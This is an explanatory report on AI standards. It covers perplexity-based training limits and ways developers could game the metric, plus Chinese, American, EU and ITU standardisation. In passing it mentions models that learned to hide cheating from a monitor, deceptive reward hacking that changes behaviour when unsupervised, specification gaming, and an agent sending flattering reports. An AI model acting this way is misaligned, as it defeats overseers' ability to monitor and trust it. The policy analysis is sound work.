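| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicts text better than o3 but scores 12 points lower on the index. A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3. Three of Anthropic's own models, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet, had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

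Kaplan's second objection is that the number is easy to game, because changing the training set-or the test format can move it. Companies usually try to make their models look good on a test, but under a limit they would have a reason to make them look worse. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a very capable model built never to use the letter Z. If that model gives tokens containing Z zero probability, its loss is infinite on any test text that includes one.

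A subtler version would be enough. Suppose one test token in 100 contains a Z, and the developer trains the model to give each of those tokens a chance of one in a billion. Those tokens would contribute 0.01 × ln(1,000,000,000), or about 0.21, to the model's loss. A model with a true loss of 0.76 would then score about 0.96, close to GPT-3.5, despite keeping almost all of its ability.

An auditor who read the training data would probably notice the missing letter. It would be harder to judge a company that changed its method, for example by training the model to predict several tokens at once, and said it had scientific reasons. Larsen and colleagues want auditors to inspect the training methods and data, and perhaps to train the model a little further to bring out hidden abilities. This could work, but it loses much of the simplicity that made perplexity appealing.

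A model's score can mislead even if nobody cheats. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that perplexity does not always favour the more accurate model. For example, two models might answer the same ten questions, each with two possible answers. One model gets nine right, giving the correct answer a 99 per cent chance each time, but gives it only a 0.1 per cent chance on the tenth. Its average loss, from which perplexity is calculated, is 0.70. A more cautious model gets eight right at 70 per cent and gives the correct answer 30 per cent on the other two. Its average loss is 0.53, so it has the better (lower) perplexity despite making twice as many mistakes.

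The third objection is that companies unable to improve pretraining would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warns "may be a more dangerous path". The experiment by Baker and colleagues, in which models learned to hide their cheating, supports this concern. A limit on perplexity could therefore slow the gains in ability from pretraining while encouraging the stage of training in which models learn to get round a monitor.

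Kaplan would combine several measures, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research, and have outside evaluators check them. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) similarly wants more attention to monitoring and to AI's share of the work of building new models. These measures are closer to what people fear, but none has a formula as settled as the one for perplexity. Anthropic's capability index is also internal, so a rival would have little reason to accept a limit based on it.

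### Choosing a limit

Even if perplexity could be measured perfectly, it would still be unclear where to set the threshold. The AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observed that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. thezvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes the remark and points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar losses despite being almost three years apart. If developers had agreed in 2023 not to go below GPT-4's loss, they could still have made most of the progress of those years through reinforcement learning.

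Pachocki acknowledges this gap, and also that companies are hard to compare, that perplexity is only weakly linked to specific dangers, and that nobody knows how low perplexity can go. Some text is unpredictable even to a perfect reader, so perplexity has a floor above 1. Near that floor, a tiny improvement might represent a large gain in ability.

The milestone developers must reach before passing a limit is a bigger difficulty for alignment. They are supposed to wait until they can understand and monitor their models well enough, but OpenAI has not defined "well enough", and models can recognise when they are being tested, which makes the available tests less reliable. The proposal puts a number on capability, which was already easier to measure, but leaves the alignment requirement to be agreed later.

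Another risk is that companies would keep finding better training methods while a limit was in force. If these methods halved the computing power needed for a given result each year, a company could get four times as much out of the same computers after a two-year limit. It might then jump ahead as soon as the limit ended, or earlier if it chose to break the limit. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang and would restrict progress on the methods too. They still favour a perplexity limit, even in its current form, if a reasonable third party judged compliance, because it would give some extra time and companies could improve it later.

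Perplexity might be more useful as a trigger for extra testing than as a limit. The code already requires developers to choose points during training at which they run quick extra tests. Computing power is one possible basis for choosing those points, and a fall in loss could be another. A false alarm would then lead to a few days of testing instead of a halted product, so companies would have less reason to manipulate the number and rivals could agree on it more easily.

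### When to standardise

*Standards for AI Governance* (Cihon, 2019) holds that standards spread good practice from the leading developers to the rest but rarely change what the leaders do. A committee mostly writes down what its members already accept, and the leaders have usually adopted it first. Safety frameworks have followed this pattern. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published theirs by May 2024, before work on the EU code began. METR (2025) then turned the code and the common elements of company policies into a public-domain template, with example wording and blanks to fill in. A new developer without a risk department can now use it to start from practices the leaders took years to work out.

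This is useful because if a leading developer finds that its model can help an attacker, other companies will probably soon have models with the same ability and need the same precautions. But it does nothing about dangers that the leaders themselves do not know how to handle, and loss of control is the clearest example.

AI Frontiers expected more from the code, predicting that it would probably make the leading companies' practices safer. The code gives these companies some reason to improve because it requires methods at the forefront of research, not only those in common use. But the companies do much of that research themselves, so they have a lot of influence over where the forefront is.

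The perplexity proposal points to another way a standard could influence the leading developers. OpenAI argues that developers need shared rules so that the cautious ones do not fall behind, and says its own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. A company in that position already knows how to stop training but lacks confidence that its rivals will stop too. A common rule could provide that confidence only if someone checked compliance and penalized violations, which a voluntary standard cannot ensure by itself. Competition law might also be an obstacle, because rivals that agree to hold back a product can look like a cartel.

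For this reason, some people see early standards mainly as preparation for regulation. Legislators who decide to act after an accident will use whatever measures exist, and would do better with ones that companies and evaluators have tried for a few years. Otherwise, they could write a bad measure into law because it is the only one available. A limit on loss, for example, could prove inadequate within a year. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o3 less than a year apart, and the loss figures alone would show almost no change between them.

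Committees could reduce this danger by standardising the measurement before setting a limit. They could specify how to adjust for tokens, who keeps the secret test texts and which changes to training a developer has to disclose. OpenAI and Anthropic have already published their curves, so a committee would have data to work with, and the companies would not have to agree on when to stop before the measurement could be standardised.

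## National strategies and their effect on the text of standards

Countries, like companies, compete in AI standardisation. China, the United States and most European countries vote on the same drafts in SC 42, the ISO and IEC subcommittee for AI, although their governments want different things from the technology. Each country has only one vote, so a government that wants its ideas in a standard has to do most of its work before the vote.

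### How a state can influence a text

In April 2024 the Standardization Administration of China (SAC) proposed international guidance on the risks of generative AI. Its proposal form, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2024), shows how a country can use several kinds of influence at once.

A country that proposes a project can choose its subject and supply the initial text. SAC offered an outline, and anyone who disliked a sentence in it had to argue for a change. SAC also supplied the project leader, an employee of the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Project leaders can't overrule the group, but they prepare the drafts and often decide which compromise the rest of the group sees first.

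SAC asked for a Technical Specification, which needs two-thirds of the votes of SC 42's P-members. Unlike an International Standard, it does not have to pass the enquiry stage.

Sending many experts gives a country more influence over the drafting, but this proposal went to a working group with an Irish convenor, so the Chinese experts still had to win over people they did not lead. Voting is more useful for stopping a text than for writing one, and Europe has an advantage in votes. Each of the EU's 27 member states has its own national body, so ten that vote alike have ten votes to China's one.

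A country can also publish a national standard first. In June 2026 China released seven standards for how AI agents identify, find and communicate with each other, according to SMM's *7 National Standards from the “Artificial Intelligence Agent Interconnection” Series Published* (2026). If Pellworth, the imaginary seller of invoice agents, rebuilt its agent to work with Chinese ones, it would want the international standard to match China's. This works less well for safety requirements, because an agent that passes a strict Chinese stop test can still work everywhere else. Its seller therefore has less reason to want the test in an international standard.

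### What China counts as leading

On 24 November 2026, China's market regulator announced that the country had led the development of 78 international AI standards. Xinhua's *China leads development of 78 international standards on AI* (2026) divides them into 29 foundational standards, on subjects such as data governance and trustworthiness, and 49 for particular sectors, such as smart cities and manufacturing. *我国牵头推动全球首个生成式人工智能治理国际标准提案* (王 and 曹, 2026) reports that China has also registered nearly 400 experts in the AI work of ISO and IEC.

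The 78 standards counted as "led" include some that are finished, such as the first part of a series on predicting when industrial machines will need maintenance. Others are only approved projects, such as a guide to smart warehouses described in 人民日报海外版's *中国牵头的AI标准，海外用起来了吗？* (2026). The same article gives 155 registrations in SC 42, but the Chinese term refers to registrations rather than people, so an expert in two working groups may be counted twice. It also mentions a different set of 78 standards, which are Chinese national standards that the government is having translated into 12 languages.

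By December 2025, Chinese experts had led six published SC 42 documents and were leading five more, according to SESEC's *Report on the Second Standards Week of SAC/TC28/SC42* (2025). SESEC is a project that follows Chinese standardisation for the EU and European standards bodies.

| Published document | Subject | Type |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 5259-4 | Data quality process | International Standard |
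| ISO/IEC 5392 | Structure of knowledge engineering systems | International Standard |
| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | Controllability | Technical Specification |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Measuring classification performance | Technical Specification |
| ISO/IEC TR 17903 | Computing devices for machine learning | Technical Report |
| ISO/IEC TR 24372 | Computational methods in AI | Technical Report |

Two of the six are only Technical Reports, but the list includes TS 8200, so China has had more influence on the SC 42 work closest to alignment than the smaller number might suggest. Chinese experts also convene two of SC 42's five main working groups, including the one on data.

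The international work is part of a larger domestic plan. In its 2024 guidelines, translated by CSET, the Chinese government treats standards as a way to develop the AI industry. Its targets for 2026 are at least 50 new national and sector standards and participation in at least 20 international ones. SESEC found that China's list of planned and existing AI standards grew from 280 to 344 in the second half of 2025. Officials told the same meeting that China was moving from dependence on foreign chips, models and test methods to a "closed-loop" system in which all of these are made at home.

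### The data quality standard

ISO/IEC 5259-4 covers how an organisation should manage the data it uses to train and test AI. Its longest list of steps concerns labelling, which means marking examples so that a model can learn from them. According to the final draft, ISO/IEC's *Data quality process framework* (2024), the market for labelling services had become mature enough to need international standards. The document covers labelling from writing the first instructions through assigning tasks to correcting mistakes.

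Its list of abbreviations includes the acceptance quality limit, a factory inspection tool that is roughly the highest share of faulty items a buyer will tolerate. Suppose Pellworth pays a firm to label 10,000 old invoices as genuine or fraudulent, and chooses for itself a limit of 1 per cent wrong labels. It might check 200 labels and accept the batch if no more than five are wrong. A batch with exactly 1 per cent of errors would have two in such a sample on average, so accepting up to five allows for bad luck.

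The attention to labelling probably partly reflects Chinese practice. China has a large labelling industry and published its own national standard on labelling data for machine learning in 2023. But American AI companies also buy labels on a large scale, and they would find nothing unfamiliar in the steps. The principles also include protecting the health and well-being of labellers, which labour campaigners have called for in Kenya and elsewhere.

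付 (2026), in *我国牵头研制29项人工智能基础共性国际标准*, reports that a senior official at the institute that coordinates much of China's work in SC 42 said European bodies had adopted ISO/IEC's *Data quality process framework* (2025) as an important technical reference for assessing compliance. The standard confirms the adoption, stating that CEN approved the text "without any modification" on 18 May 2025 and that CEN's members in 34 countries had to make it a national standard by that November.

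The claim about compliance is overstated. CEN is a private association, not an EU institution, and the foreword to the European version mentions no Commission request or EU law. The standard gives no presumption of conformity with the AI Act, and JTC 21, the European committee on AI, is writing a separate standard on data to provide one.

### The guidance on generative AI

ISO's Chinese-led TS 25568, *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems*, has more to do with alignment. Its June 2024 outline describes an alignment problem more plainly than most SC 42 documents do. One objective is to avoid "uncontrollable model autonomy", and the example is deceptive reward hacking, in which a model learns to behave differently with and without human supervision in order to earn higher rewards. The outline also links this behaviour to training on human feedback.

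Much of the outline's wording is not distinctively Chinese. The phrases "obscene, degrading, and/or abusive content" and "dangerous or violent recommendations" both appear in a draft on generative AI that NIST, the American measurement institute, published two months earlier. The outline's bibliography lists only ISO and IEC documents, but the match is too close to be a coincidence.

One clause, which would require generated content to align with "mainstream social values and objective laws", seems to show more Chinese influence. China's 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms also require companies to uphold mainstream values, and "objective laws" is probably a literal translation of a Chinese phrase for how nature and society work. Under a later clause on fairness, content should reflect society's "various preferences", and another clause includes a warning against locking in one set of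 values. A company trying to follow all three would have to decide what to do when a minority disagreed with the mainstream.

Another passage may owe more to industry than to the state. It says that holding any single company accountable for malicious users is unreasonable, and that the businesses offering a service are better placed to manage those users than the model's developer. This position suits Alibaba, which develops models, but an American developer would probably have welcomed it too.

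In the outline, the clauses on risk analysis had headings but no text, and the clause on controls was blank. SAC had aimed for a committee draft in August 2025, but the committee ballot opened on 8 May 2026, according to ISO/IEC's *Guidance on addressing risks in generative AI systems* (2026). Committee drafts normally circulate only among members, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the draft still includes the phrase "mainstream social values".

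China does not seem to plan to adopt the finished text. At the December 2025 meeting, drafters from Alibaba Cloud presented a national standard that borrowed the international framework but expected to rewrite most of the details to suit China. SESEC reports that the changes would be too large to count even as a modified adoption, and that many experts wanted to publish the national version first. A state can therefore lead work on an international standard to shape what others do while keeping different rules at home.

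### Loss of control in TC260's framework

TC260, the committee that drafts China's cybersecurity standards, published its first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* describes this framework as a "toolbox" that prepared for more detailed rules, not as hard law. The framework already warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and try to take control from humans, but it treated this as a distant possibility and listed it near the end of a long list of risks.

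Version 2.0 of the framework, released in September 2025, made preventing loss of control over AI one of its principles. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) see growing concern in China about this risk and about the misuse of open-source models, alongside an older concern with online content. A Chinese researcher told China Daily that the aim had shifted from preventing risks to keeping AI under human control, and presented the framework as a move towards international norms.

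Version 2.0 of TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework gives technical recommendations for each stage of an AI system's life, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. TC260 issued it in Chinese and English at the same time, presumably to reach foreign readers. Version 2.0 does not set a pass mark for loss of control.

### The American preference for industry

The United States relies on companies to write standards. A private organisation, ANSI, represents the country in ISO, and the government takes part as one interested party among many. Successive administrations have argued that companies know the technology best and will use the standards they write. But companies send experts where they see a commercial reason to. If no American company expects to gain from a demanding test of whether an AI system can be stopped, the delegation may have nobody whose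 job is to propose one.

The US government can still influence standards through NIST, whose voluntary frameworks other countries often borrow from. But NIST's instructions depend on the president. President Biden's 2023 order told NIST to develop guidelines for "safe, secure, and trustworthy" AI (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, *Aiming for AI Interoperability*, 2025). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 and replaced it with one about maintaining American dominance in AI.

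In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI Risk Management Framework. It also accused Chinese companies of trying to shape international standards for facial recognition and surveillance, and directed the State and Commerce departments to use the United States' position in standards bodies to promote American values and counter authoritarian influence.

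NIST's work on agents has been more technical. In January 2026 its Center for AI Standards and Innovation asked the public for information about securing agents. Besides hijacking and poisoned data, the centre named dangers that arise without an attacker, such as specification gaming, in which a system meets the letter of its instructions in a way nobody intended. It also asked how far people can undo an agent's unwanted actions. In February the centre launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative, which supports industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity.

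Treating misaligned behaviour as a security problem has a practical advantage because companies already pay for security, and an administration that dislikes regulation can support it without endorsing a broader theory of AI risk. But this approach may miss misbehaviour that doesn't breach a system. For example, if Pellworth's hiring agent praises weak candidates because recruiters reward cheerful reports, a security team may never look into it.

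### Why the EU writes its own texts

European bodies adopt international standards unchanged where they can, as CEN did with ISO/IEC 5259-4. JTC 21 writes its own standards when the law requires something the international text leaves out, most often the protection of fundamental rights.

International standards and the EU's AI Act treat data quality differently. ISO and IEC define it as how well data meet the organisation's own requirements for a given context. Under the principles in ISO/IEC 5259-4, the process should also take account of the organisation's requirements for fairness and ethics. Article 10 of the AI Act instead requires companies to check the data used for high-risk systems for biases that could harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination.

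Suppose Pellworth trains its hiring agent on 5,000 old applications that managers labelled "good" or "poor", and the managers marked down anyone with a foreign surname. If Pellworth's only requirement is that the labels match the managers' decisions, the data can pass every check in 5259-4, but Article 10 would still require Pellworth to look for the bias and deal with it.

ISO and the AI Act also define risk differently. ISO's general definition is the effect of uncertainty on objectives, while the AI Act's is based on the probability and severity of harm. SC 42 could in principle adopt the European definition, but countries outside the EU would have little reason to vote for a text built on the EU's charter of rights.

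Since 2023, the EU has also allowed only national standards bodies to take the main decisions on standards that the Commission requests. The Commission was partly concerned about ETSI, a European telecommunications standards body in which companies, some of them foreign, vote directly. It sent its request for AI standards to CEN and CENELEC. These arrangements keep foreign governments from voting on how European law works in practice, though employees of foreign companies can still take part through a national body.

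### Human oversight in three sets of rules

China, the United States and the EU all want people to oversee AI, but their texts differ in force and detail. The Chinese column draws on SESEC's *Translation of Official Interpretation of TC260-005* (2026). For the second check, it also draws on a proposed standard for agents that process data, summarised in SESEC's *Overview of TC260 First Standards Week 2026* (2026).

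| Clause | China | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic rule | Maintain human control, as a minimum requirement | Define, assess and document oversight according to the organisation's own policies | People must be able to oversee a high-risk system effectively while it is in use |
| Second human check | Two people verify, where necessary, in high-impact cases such as critical infrastructure and state authorities | None | Two people confirm a match by a remote biometric identification system, with exceptions for areas such as policing |
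| Source | TC260-005; proposed agent standard | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Article 14 of the AI Act |
| Force | Reference guideline; proposal | Voluntary | Law, with high-risk duties from December 2027 |

SESEC's *SAC/TC260(Cybersecurity) Publishes Reference AI Ethics-Safety Guidelines* (2026) explains that China's TC260-005 creates no new rules, although its text sounds the strictest. Its phrase "maintain human control" is also too broad to test without further detail. The American text is the easiest to audit because an auditor can read Pellworth's policy and check whether Pellworth follows it, but Pellworth decides what the policy says.

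The Chinese and EU clauses on a second check use nearly the same mechanism to protect different things. China's proposal focuses on infrastructure, the state and risky automated operations. The EU's clause, in Article 14, protects people whom a camera system may have misidentified. If Pellworth's invoice agent paid bills for a public hospital, the Chinese proposal might require two people to approve certain actions, but Article 14 would not apply because the agent is not high-risk. In the EU, two people would have to confirm a match from a face-recognition camera unless an exception applied. Whether the Chinese proposal covered the match would depend on who was using the camera and for what.

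The three documents are close enough on stopping a system that an engineer could design one pause function to satisfy them all. Article 14 of the EU AI Act calls for a stop button or a similar procedure that brings the system to a safe state. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework calls for ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use. Under ISO/IEC TS 8200, whose development Chinese experts led, a controllable system has to carry out its controller's instructions.

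None of these clauses specifies how to test an agent that has a reason to resist. China and the United States have at least begun to write documents specifically about agents, but Nannini and colleagues point out that the AI Act and its draft standards do not use "agent" as a legal category. The EU left the category out so that its rules would not go out of date with each new design. As a result, problems specific to agents have to be handled under clauses written for all AI systems.

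### Harmful content

Rules on content differ much more. In 2024 TC260 published basic security requirements for generative AI services (TC260-003), which China made a national standard the following year. The requirements list 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values". They also require at least 90 per cent of answers to be acceptable in a manual check of at least 1,000 test questions. The model must refuse at least 95 per cent of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer.

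TC260 wrote a performance requirement with a test method and a threshold, which SC 42's standards on AI behaviour lack. It could do so because the government had already decided which content was unacceptable. The numbers give companies a definite target, but the judgement still isn't objective because testers have to decide whether each answer passes.

The same answer can help a model pass an evaluation in China and count against it in the United States. In the AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST's centre to evaluate Chinese models for censorship and for alignment with the Communist Party's positions. The centre reported that September that models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek repeated misleading party narratives about four times as often as American models did. A separate executive order told federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral.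 The EU mostly limits illegal content through other laws and thinks of harm mainly in terms of individual rights. Anyone setting an international pass mark for harmful content would have to choose between these positions or make it so vague that each government could interpret it to fit its own.

### Whether rivalry leaves only procedure

One explanation for why international AI standards contain so little is that rivalry between countries removes contested values and leaves procedure. The content of the standards fits this explanation well. China expects to rewrite its own international guidance before using it at home, the EU adds the missing rights in separate standards, and the United States has told NIST to delete subjects the previous administration considered important.

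But rivalry between China and the United States cannot be the whole reason for the lack of numerical thresholds in international standards. Neither country has a vote in JTC 21, yet that committee's quality management standard, EN 18286, sets no error limits either. An international committee would probably leave many thresholds to companies even without this rivalry.

Another view is that rivals can still agree on technical safety. Hardly any government wants an agent that ignores its own operator, whatever it wants the agent to say about politics. The best evidence is TS 8200, a Chinese-led text on controllability that passed through a committee with an American secretariat. Since then, the Chinese-led outline has named deceptive reward hacking, and NIST has named specification gaming.

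Some of this agreement is weaker than the shared terms suggest. NIST and the Chinese-led outline both use the term "specification gaming", but the outline uses it in the title of a clause about AI that incites, deceives or manipulates the public. The behaviour NIST meant is closer to deceptive reward hacking, which the outline covers in a different clause. Two delegations could therefore approve the same heading and then write tests for different behaviours.

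Governments may also hesitate to share the tests themselves or their results. A scenario that tests whether a model can evade its monitor also reveals something about how to evade the monitor, and a rival who saw the results would learn how capable the model is. Definitions, reporting formats and methods for comparing laboratories are easier to share.

The second view is still more convincing for alignment. The texts on stopping a system are already compatible. They mainly lack a reliable way to test a model that recognises when it is being tested, and a diplomatic agreement would not supply one. TS 25568 will provide better evidence than any joint statement on AI safety. If SC 42 fills the empty clause on controls with a procedure for comparing a model's behaviour with and without supervision, rival states will have agreed on something an auditor could use.

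## The ITU and the choice of forum

A government that wants an AI standard can choose where to propose it. In SC 42 it has to work through its national standards body, but in the ITU, a UN agency founded on a treaty, it takes part directly as a member state.

### A standards body whose members are states

The ITU has 194 member states, and its standardisation sector, ITU-T, publishes standards called Recommendations. Companies and universities that pay to join ITU-T can submit drafts to its study groups and argue for them there. At ISO or IEC, they would first have to persuade a national committee.

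ITU-T approves Recommendations in two ways. Once a study group is satisfied with a technical text, members have four weeks to comment, and ITU-T approves the text without a vote if nobody raises a substantive objection. Texts with implications for policy or regulation take a slower route. The ITU asks all member states whether the study group may decide on the text, and at least 70 per cent of those that reply must agree. Any member state present at the study group's meeting can then block the text, whereas an objector at ISO needs allies to defeat a draft. Someone proposing an ITU standard therefore has good reason to present it as purely technical.

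Recommendations have been free to read online since 2007, which matters to ministries with little money for standards. The ITU also trains officials to use them. According to the ITU's *Report on PP Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2026), a Japanese-funded project trained 253 people from 16 countries in AI technology and standards in 2025. A country with a small standards body may copy a Recommendation into its telecoms licences or purchasing rules instead of writing its own text, so Recommendations can have the most influence in countries that did little to draft them.

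### Where to propose a stop signal

Suppose a government wants AI agents to stop when they receive a signal over a network. It needs one standard for the signal's format and another for how agents respond. It could take them to three forums.

| | ITU-T | ISO and IEC | IETF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part | States, with companies and universities as paying members | National standards bodies and the experts they appoint | Individual engineers |
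| Price of the finished text | Free | Usually paid | Free |
| Main advantage for the stop signal | Reaches ministries and regulators directly | Already has a specification on controllability | Includes the engineers who would build the signal into networks |

The government would probably do best to take the signal format to the IETF, the internet standards body, because a format is useful only if software makers adopt it. A standard for the agent's response fits better with ISO and IEC, where it could build on TS 8200. The ITU would be attractive if the government mainly wanted other governments to require the signal, or if it expected to lose in the other two forums.

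The Internet Society's *Background Paper on ITU Plenipotentiary 2026* (2026) argues that internet protocols belong in the IETF and similar bodies, where anyone can take part and adoption is voluntary. It accepts ITU studies of AI if they stay within the agency's technical remit and do not duplicate work elsewhere. The Internet Society supports the IETF, so it is not neutral, but duplication is a real problem. Pellworth, the imaginary seller of invoice agents, would gain nothing from having to support two incompatible stop signals, for example.

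Unlike ISO and the IETF, the ITU can also negotiate treaties. In *Call for AI Red Lines*, Hill (2025) urged an ITU expert group to back binding rules on the use of AI in international telecommunications services. Such rules would not cover most of what a developer does while training a model in its own data centre. They would also be hard to agree on. When states last revised the ITU's telecommunications regulations, in Dubai in 2012, only 89 of the 144 countries present signed the result. The Internet Society opposes reopening the negotiations.

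### What the ITU has standardised in AI

The ITU's count of more than 470 AI standards and related publications includes unfinished work. Many of these documents concern the use of AI in networks, for example to predict call quality or balance traffic. One study group has written a standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, and another has written one on methods and metrics for monitoring machine learning.

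*Architectural framework for machine learning in future networks* (ITU-T Y.3172, 2019) is a good example of an architecture standard. It divides a machine-learning system in a telephone network into a chain of parts. One part collects data, another prepares it, a model makes a prediction, and a later part sends the result to the equipment that acts on it. Between the model and the equipment, a policy stage lets the operator apply its own rules, such as allowing major changes only at night, when few people are using the network. The Recommendation also describes a sandbox, a separate environment where engineers can train a model and see its effects before using it on the live network.

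Both are useful safety measures. The policy stage works much like Pellworth's payment gateway. But Y.3172 leaves the rules to the operator, who could follow the architecture and still write a rule that lets everything through. It also sets no maximum rate of harmful actions and has no test of whether a model behaves differently in the sandbox.

In 2025 the ITU published Recommendation F.748.44, which gives assessment criteria for benchmarks of foundation models, the large models on which companies build other products. A benchmark consists of tasks, data and a way of scoring the answers, so this is a test method. Two laboratories can use a benchmark to compare models, but it has no pass mark unless somebody adds one. A study group is also preparing a benchmarking framework for generative AI in telecoms.

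The ITU's newer work covers embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body such as a robot. The ITU lists a new standard and a new focus group on the subject. Focus groups prepare ideas but cannot approve Recommendations. ISO is a better source for numerical safety limits for robots. Its specification for robots that work beside people gives maximum contact forces for different parts of the body, such as 65 newtons for the face, roughly the weight of a 6.6-kilogram object. ISO could set this limit because researchers can measure when pressure begins to hurt, and the limit applies whatever software controls the robot.

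The ITU work closest to alignment is on the security of AI agents. ITU-T's security group is developing standards on threats to agents, frameworks for trusting them and ways to manage their identities. An identity standard could help a hospital work out which agent paid a fraudster, or let a bank refuse instructions from an agent it does not recognise. But it would not show whether a properly identified agent had reported its work honestly.

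### Facial recognition in 2019

In December 2019 the Financial Times reported that Chinese companies, including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom, were shaping ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. One draft proposed uses including police checks in public places, attendance checks for employees, and comparing faces with a police list to find suspects.

Human rights specialists objected that the drafts went beyond technical matters. A standard on image quality helps a camera and a database work together, but a list of uses suggests what a government may reasonably do with them. Mehwish Ansari of Article 19, a group that defends freedom of expression, told the newspaper that hardly any specialists in human rights or data protection attended ITU standards meetings. The newspaper also reported that countries in Africa, the Middle East and Asia often adopt ITU standards as policy,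 which made the lack of expertise more serious.

The ITU approved some of the companies' texts. In June 2019, six months before the report, it had approved a standard from ZTE and China Telecom on smart street lights, which can carry video cameras. It also continued to approve standards on video surveillance after the objections. The facial-recognition draft is harder to trace because the ITU publishes finished Recommendations for free but generally restricts working drafts to its members, so outsiders often cannot see who changed a text or why.

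The companies had understandable commercial reasons to propose these standards, since a maker whose design matches a standard can sell more easily to governments that require it. Similarly, if the ITU approved an AI developer's test of whether agents accept shutdown, that developer's products would have an advantage, even if the test were too easy to pass.

### The "New IP" proposal

The Internet Protocol (IP) is the set of rules for sending data across the internet. It divides data into packets, each with its destination address, and routers forward them on a best-effort basis, with no guaranteed arrival time.

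In September 2019, Huawei, two state-owned Chinese network operators and China's industry ministry proposed that the ITU begin work on a replacement called "New IP". They argued that the existing rules would not cope with holographic calls, remote surgery or networks that combine satellites with factory machines. In Huawei's design, a packet could carry a "contract" as well as an address. Every router on the way would read the contract, which might require the packet to arrive within ten milliseconds. Addresses could also vary in length, so a tiny sensor could have a shorter one than a data centre.

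The IETF replied in March 2020 that it saw no evidence that engineers could not meet these needs by extending the existing protocols, as they had done for decades. A second, incompatible system could also split the internet. The Financial Times reported that the United States, Britain and Sweden were among the plan's opponents and that Russia supported it.

Another objection was about control. Delegates told the newspaper that the design could include a "shut up command" that would let a central point in the network cut off data to or from an address. Huawei said its aim was purely technical. Such a command could stop an attack that floods a hospital's website with traffic, and today it could cut off an AI agent that was sending money through a forgotten connection. But it could also cut off a news site. A standard for stopping AI agents from inside the network would have the same problem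 unless it limited who could use the command and against whom.

New IP did not become an ITU standard. The study groups did not agree to take it up, and the ITU's standardisation assembly did not adopt it in March 2022. Parts of the plan returned under other names, including "future vertical communication networks". The two cases suggest that the ITU approves a text more easily when it describes equipment that governments can buy. A new internet protocol also needs the cooperation of companies and engineers around the world, many of whom were already working together in the IETF.

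### Artificial intelligence at the Doha conference

States set the limits of the ITU's work at its Plenipotentiary Conference, which meets every four years. The 2026 conference took place in Doha from 9 to 27 November. Its starting point on AI was the ITU's *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)*, the first resolution on AI from any Plenipotentiary Conference. Global Partners Digital's *Key takeaways from the 2022 ITU Plenipotentiary* notes that the resolution directs the ITU to continue its AI work "within its mandate and core competencies".

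The United States had helped to create that resolution, which was based on two proposals, Canada and United States' *Draft New Resolution [CAN/USA-1]* (2022) and one from Europe. Two years later, Australia, Canada and United States' *Draft New Resolution [AUS/CAN/USA-AI]* (2024) called for standards work on AI "in support of telecommunications/ICT". The 2024 standardisation assembly in New Delhi adopted a resolution with nearly the same phrase in its title. APT's *New Res (AI)*, a joint Asia-Pacific proposal with a Chinese delegate as lead contact and assistance from India, Malaysia and Iran, calls instead for standards work "to ensure Artificial Intelligence safety and trustworthiness" in telecoms. Neither version would put the ITU in charge of AI in general, but the Asia-Pacific text makes safety the purpose of the work.

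The United States wanted the Doha conference to narrow the ITU's role. According to *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*, a CircleID opinion article by the telecoms specialist Anthony Rutkowski, the United States proposed replacing "artificial intelligence" in Resolution 214 with "super intelligence", removing references to shared concerns, and barring ITU work that supports the governance, regulation or ethics of AI. Rutkowski opposed these changes. He identifies the proposal as the tenth addendum to the United States' *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The ITU's public list shows that this addendum went online on 25 October.

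| Proposer | Change sought to Resolution 214 |
|---|---|
| United States | New terminology and a ban on work supporting AI governance, regulation or ethics |
| African Telecommunication Union | Modest changes |
| CEPT, the body for European telecoms authorities | Modest changes |
| Australia | Modest changes |
| China, India and Viet Nam | Modest changes |
| Arab States | Modest changes |

"Modest" is Rutkowski's description, and the five proposals may have differed from one another. The American proposal had no co-sponsor, although Canada had joined the United States in 2022, and both Canada and Australia had in 2024. CEPA's *Why the Next UN Tech Election Matters* had warned that one vote is not enough to win at the ITU, and that the United States would exclude itself from discussions if it reflexively rejected certain phrases.

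The ITU announced the result under the heading "Governments achieve consensus on AI, digital resilience and lunar communications", in ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026). The fuller summary in *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies*, by Gibson (2026), lists three aims for AI:

- promote the secure and interoperable use of AI;
- support international AI standards and best practices that make communications more efficient and resilient;
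- help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

This summary does not mention AI governance, regulation, ethics, testing models or keeping them under human control. The word "safe" appears in the list of priorities only about children's use of communications technology.

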